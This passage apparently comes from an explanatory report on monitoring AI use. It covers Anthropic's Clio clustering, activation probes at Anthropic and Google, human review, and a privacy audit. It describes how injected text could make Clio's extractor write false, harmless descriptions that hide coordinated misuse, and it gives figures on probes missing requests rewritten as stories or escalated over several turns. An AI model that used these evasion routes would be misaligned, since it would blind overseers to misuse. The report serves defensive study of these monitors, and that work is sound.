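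Clio clusters conversations by facets, the descriptions that an extractor model writes of each one, so its clustering is not an independent check on the extractor. If injected text makes the extractor write a different harmless facet for each conversation in a coordinated network, those conversations will be scattered among clusters of honest users' conversations. When using Clio for safety monitoring, an operator could also compare the raw transcripts using an embedding model, which doesn't follow instructions. Tamkin and colleagues describe only networks that Anthropic caught, so their cases don't show how many Clio missed.

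### Classifiers that read activations

While a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the words. The simplest kind computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations at one token, *w* and *b* are learned from labelled examples, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A probe receives no written instructions and writes no answer, so a user can't order it to change its verdict. But the activations still depend on the user's words, and the right words can make a harmful request resemble a harmless one.

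Probes need very little extra computation, because the assistant has already computed the activations to reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model.

A system built at Anthropic is meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with slightly more weight on the probe. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

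Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts trying to get past the version with a probe. They found one serious weakness, defined as a method that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. In an earlier version without a probe, testers had found five such weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that earlier rate, testers would find one weakness or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

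Better evidence that probes fail differently comes from about 7,000 recorded exchanges with testers. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. A probe and a classifier together also stopped more attacks than two classifiers together. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weighting for each pair using the test data, which makes all the pairs look somewhat better than they are. They also trained this probe on labels from another classifier, so it may miss the same attacks as that classifier.

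In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google drew on their findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers simply asked to classify each prompt, with the probe they selected for further tests.

| Harmful requests | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
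|---|---|---|
| Short and plainly worded | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Placed in very long prompts full of code | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Escalating over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Disguised with published jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as part of a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither the probe nor Gemini is always better, so using both could help. If the system flagged every request that either one flagged, 8.8% of the rewritten requests would go undetected, assuming the two checks' misses were unrelated. If the probe missed every request that Gemini missed, 20.7% would go undetected, the same as with Gemini alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the story versions without revising them in response to the probe, so an attacker who could try repeatedly might evade detection more often. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

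The low figure for long prompts comes from a probe that averages its scores over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. A simple probe that averages over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, because a short harmful request hardly changes an average over so many harmless tokens. Harmless padding, which defeated several safety judges in earlier tests, is much less effective at hiding a request from the ten-token probe.

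To save money, Kramár and colleagues also tried using the probe alone for clear cases and Gemini only for the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. This made fewer errors than either check alone, though the error ranges were wide. Similarly, the classifier in Anthropic's system reads only what the probe sends on. In both systems, a harmful request that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches the larger model, just as a conversation that Clio's screener rejects never reaches the later stages. An operator could estimate how often this happens by sending the larger model a random sample of the cases that the probe scores as harmless.

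Neither study tested text addressed to a monitoring model, but a probe on the assistant would have an advantage against such text. The probe produces its score before the monitoring model reads the log, so an injection that misleads the extractor can't change the score. If the operator stores the score with the conversation, a high score next to a harmless facet gives staff a reason to review the conversation. But a probe responds only to the kind of harm it was trained to detect, and it can't be used to check whether a cluster's name is accurate.

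### Human reviewers

A human reviewer reading a log won't mistake a user's sentence for an order from their employer, as a language model can, but what the reviewer notices still depends on what the pipeline shows them.

In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had a rule against taking automatic action based only on Clio clusters. The rule did not cover Anthropic's separate safety classifiers, which could block conversations automatically. Anthropic doesn't say in its 2026 account of the research pilot whether the rule still applies.

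Such a rule protects people whom a false description would incriminate, but it doesn't help when a false description makes a cluster of misuse look harmless, because staff then have no reason to investigate the cluster.

In a safety run, authorized staff can open example conversations from a cluster, which is a quick way to check the cluster's name. If an attacker has renamed a cluster of shop notices after vegetable gardening and 95% of its conversations are still about shop notices, one randomly chosen conversation has a 95% chance of exposing the false name. Finding the planted conversations takes more reading. If they make up 5% of the cluster, a reviewer has to open 59 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The conversations have to be chosen at random because the same injected text could affect a model's choices.

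Reviewers of research runs can't make this comparison. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic's staff read every open-ended cluster's name and description before the outside researchers received them, but not the conversations. Anthropic reports how much they redacted or removed:

| Study | Share of clusters | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

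Staff withheld descriptions of how users had got around Anthropic's safeguards as well as poor-quality descriptions, so these figures are not error rates. The Oxford figures leave out the facet that Anthropic removed entirely. If users had tried to instruct the monitoring model and Clio had described this accurately, staff might have withheld that cluster too. The absence of such clusters from the published data is therefore weak evidence that nobody tried.

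A reviewer can recognize a description that is implausible or doesn't fit the study's question, but has no reason to question a false one that sounds ordinary. Annamalai and colleagues designed the stealthy variant of their attack with such reviewers in mind but did not measure whether human readers found its descriptions suspicious.

### The Imperial College audit

Before publishing the pilot's results, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to look for privacy problems. Anthropic gave the testers the clusters it planned to publish and a list of the risks that Clio should guard against. They had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more if needed.

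Their task was to identify users or otherwise show that the data made one of the listed harms possible. Those harms include linking a named person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about someone, and connecting an organization to confidential plans. The document assumes a competent outsider with public information and the most capable AI models available.

The testers identified no users and found no violation of Anthropic's criteria. They linked one cluster to an open-source project, but Anthropic didn't count this because the link revealed nothing about any identifiable person or organization. Anthropic plans to try the testers' linking method itself on future releases.

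The result is good evidence about what a skilled reader can learn from these clusters in two weeks, but it doesn't test prompt injection. The testers couldn't plant injections because Anthropic had already collected the conversations and run the studies. They also couldn't tell whether a user had changed a description, because they didn't have the underlying conversations. Anthropic's criteria don't cover distorted findings, so even a clearly manipulated cluster name would not have counted as a violation.

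Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit, too, ignored attackers who know a study's design in advance. They argue that audits are most informative when auditors assume a stronger attacker than currently seems most practical. This is a fair criticism of using the audit as evidence against their attack, but it doesn't cast doubt on what the Imperial testers found.

The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, so their experiments leave a gap too. When they reported the vulnerability to Anthropic, the company acknowledged the risk, commented on the attack's feasibility, and said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content in facets and descriptions and tighter access to Clio. Such filters could keep a disease out of a description, but they would not reveal that planted text had changed the description.

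Auditors could test the live pipeline without reading anyone's private conversations. Anthropic could let them add their own test conversations to a sample, some with injected text and some without, and run the same study on each version. The auditors would know exactly what they had written, so they could check how the pipeline described it. Since two runs on identical data produce different clusters, they would need several runs of each version to separate the effect of the injected text from chance.
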